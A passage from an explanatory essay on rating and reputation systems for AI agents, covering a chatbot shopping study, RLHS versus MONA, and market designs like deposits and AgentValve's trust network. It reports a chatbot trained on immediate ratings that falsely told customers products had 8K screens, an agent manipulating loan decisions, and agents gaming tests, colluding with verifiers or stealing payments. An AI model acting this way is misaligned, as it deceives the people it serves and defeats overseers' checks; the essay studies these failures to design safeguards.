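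When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, its ratings rose while customers' real results got steadily worse, until the average was below zero. In one example, it told a customer who needed an 8K television that two products had 8K screens, when none did. When the simulated customer learned the outcome before rating, ratings and real results improved together. Experiments with restaurant recommendations and course advice showed a similar pattern.

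The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Each participant had a shopping requirement, consulted one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated it from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and all participants rated the chatbot again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
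| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real result for the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' immediate ratings were almost the same, although one chatbot left people much worse off. A company comparing the chatbots on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. This is strong evidence that the timing of a rating matters, at least when the buyer soon finds out whether the advice was right.

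The study also gave no further information to participants who bought nothing, so they couldn't tell whether the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. This kind of rating could also miss the booking agent that learned to discourage people from travelling, and any error that never comes to light. Liang and colleagues caution that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages.

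RLHS shows people the outcome before they give feedback, whereas MONA keeps the outcome out of the judgment. Farquhar and colleagues discuss this conflict and consider MONA's advance approval safer for future systems with superhuman abilities, when combined with other methods to deal with single-step cheating. I think the choice depends on whether the agent can affect the evidence of the outcome.

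In the shopping experiment, the chatbot couldn't change whether a television had an 8K screen, so the outcome was a fair test of its advice. In the loan experiment, the agent could influence the later decision through its tone, so judging it by results rewarded that manipulation. For the invoice agent, a bank's record of a returned payment would be a good basis for a later judgment, but the agent's own summary would not.

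### Limiting what a score can unlock

Reviewers and auditors will miss some errors, so it also matters how much damage an agent with an undeserved score can do. Chishti and colleagues propose a market for programming agents that ties reputation to evidence of checked work. Each entry in an agent's record states the task, the verification method, the result and how strong that method is. Running tests ranks between an automated scan and an expert review. If a dispute later reverses the result, the entry changes too.

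Agents would also have to put down a deposit, which they could lose for poor work. In the earlier example of an agent that could steal 500 and expected only 250 from future fees, a deposit of more than 250 would make honesty the better choice if the market always detected the theft and the agent had nothing to gain from starting over under a new name. Deposits also keep out honest newcomers who can't afford them.

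Nobody has built or tested this system. Chishti and colleagues say there is still no agreed way to measure how strong a verification is. They also warn that agents could learn to pass familiar tests without being competent, and that a verifier could collude with an agent to approve bad work. They suggest generating new tests and assigning verifiers at random, which would make both tricks harder.

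*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) directly limits the money at risk. On the ERC-8004 registries, fake reviewers can raise an agent's score for a few cents, and there is no limit to how much a client could lose by paying more to agents with higher scores. AgentValve replaces the public score with a network of limited trust. Each link sets how much one agent will risk on another, and a payment can go ahead only if a path from the buyer to the seller has enough unused trust.

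Suppose two honest agents each trust a dishonest seller with 10. The seller can create thousands of fake identities that trust one another with 1,000 each, but every payment from an honest buyer must still cross one of the two links from the honest agents, so honest buyers can have at most 20 at risk at any moment.

A payment reserves the trust it uses until the buyer gives feedback. A positive rating releases the trust and adds a direct link from the buyer to the seller, worth as much as the payment. A neutral rating only releases the trust, and a negative rating removes it permanently. People's judgments still count, but one bad rating can remove only the trust that supported that payment, so a competitor can't ruin an agent's record with a single extreme score.

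A dishonest buyer could still pay for good work and then complain about it, which would use up honest agents' trust in one another. AgentValve limits this damage by limiting the number of links in a path. With a limit of six links, each unit the buyer pays to honest agents can destroy at most five units of trust between them.

Zhang and colleagues built a prototype and tested it on a local copy of Ethereum's software, using artificial networks and one based on real transactions from January to August 2026. With 10,000 fake identities, the money at risk stayed at the limit, while two simple scoring rules allowed 10,000 times as much. The researchers simulated the attackers, and the result mostly confirms what the mathematics guarantees. Approving a payment over a single direct link would cost about $0.04 to $0.21.

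This protection led the system to reject many payments. On the network based on real transactions, it approved only 13% of sampled payments under the tightest restrictions on paths and 50% under the loosest. For 44% of the sampled payments, there wasn't enough trust between buyer and seller by any route. On a large artificial network with many more links, the system approved at least 99% with paths of up to eight links and at least two paths per payment. The design may therefore work better in a mature market than in the present one.

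The limit also applies only at any one moment, so it doesn't cap losses over time. A new seller that pays a non-refundable fee of 10 to be trusted with 10 gains nothing by stealing that amount straight away. But if it first does one honest job for 10 and gets a positive rating, buyers can trust it with 20. A patient cheat can keep building trust this way before stealing.

If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud and gives no feedback before the deadline, AgentValve treats the rating as neutral and releases the trust, so the seller can cheat again. A longer deadline would give buyers more time to discover fraud, but it would also tie up the trust that honest sellers need for their next job.
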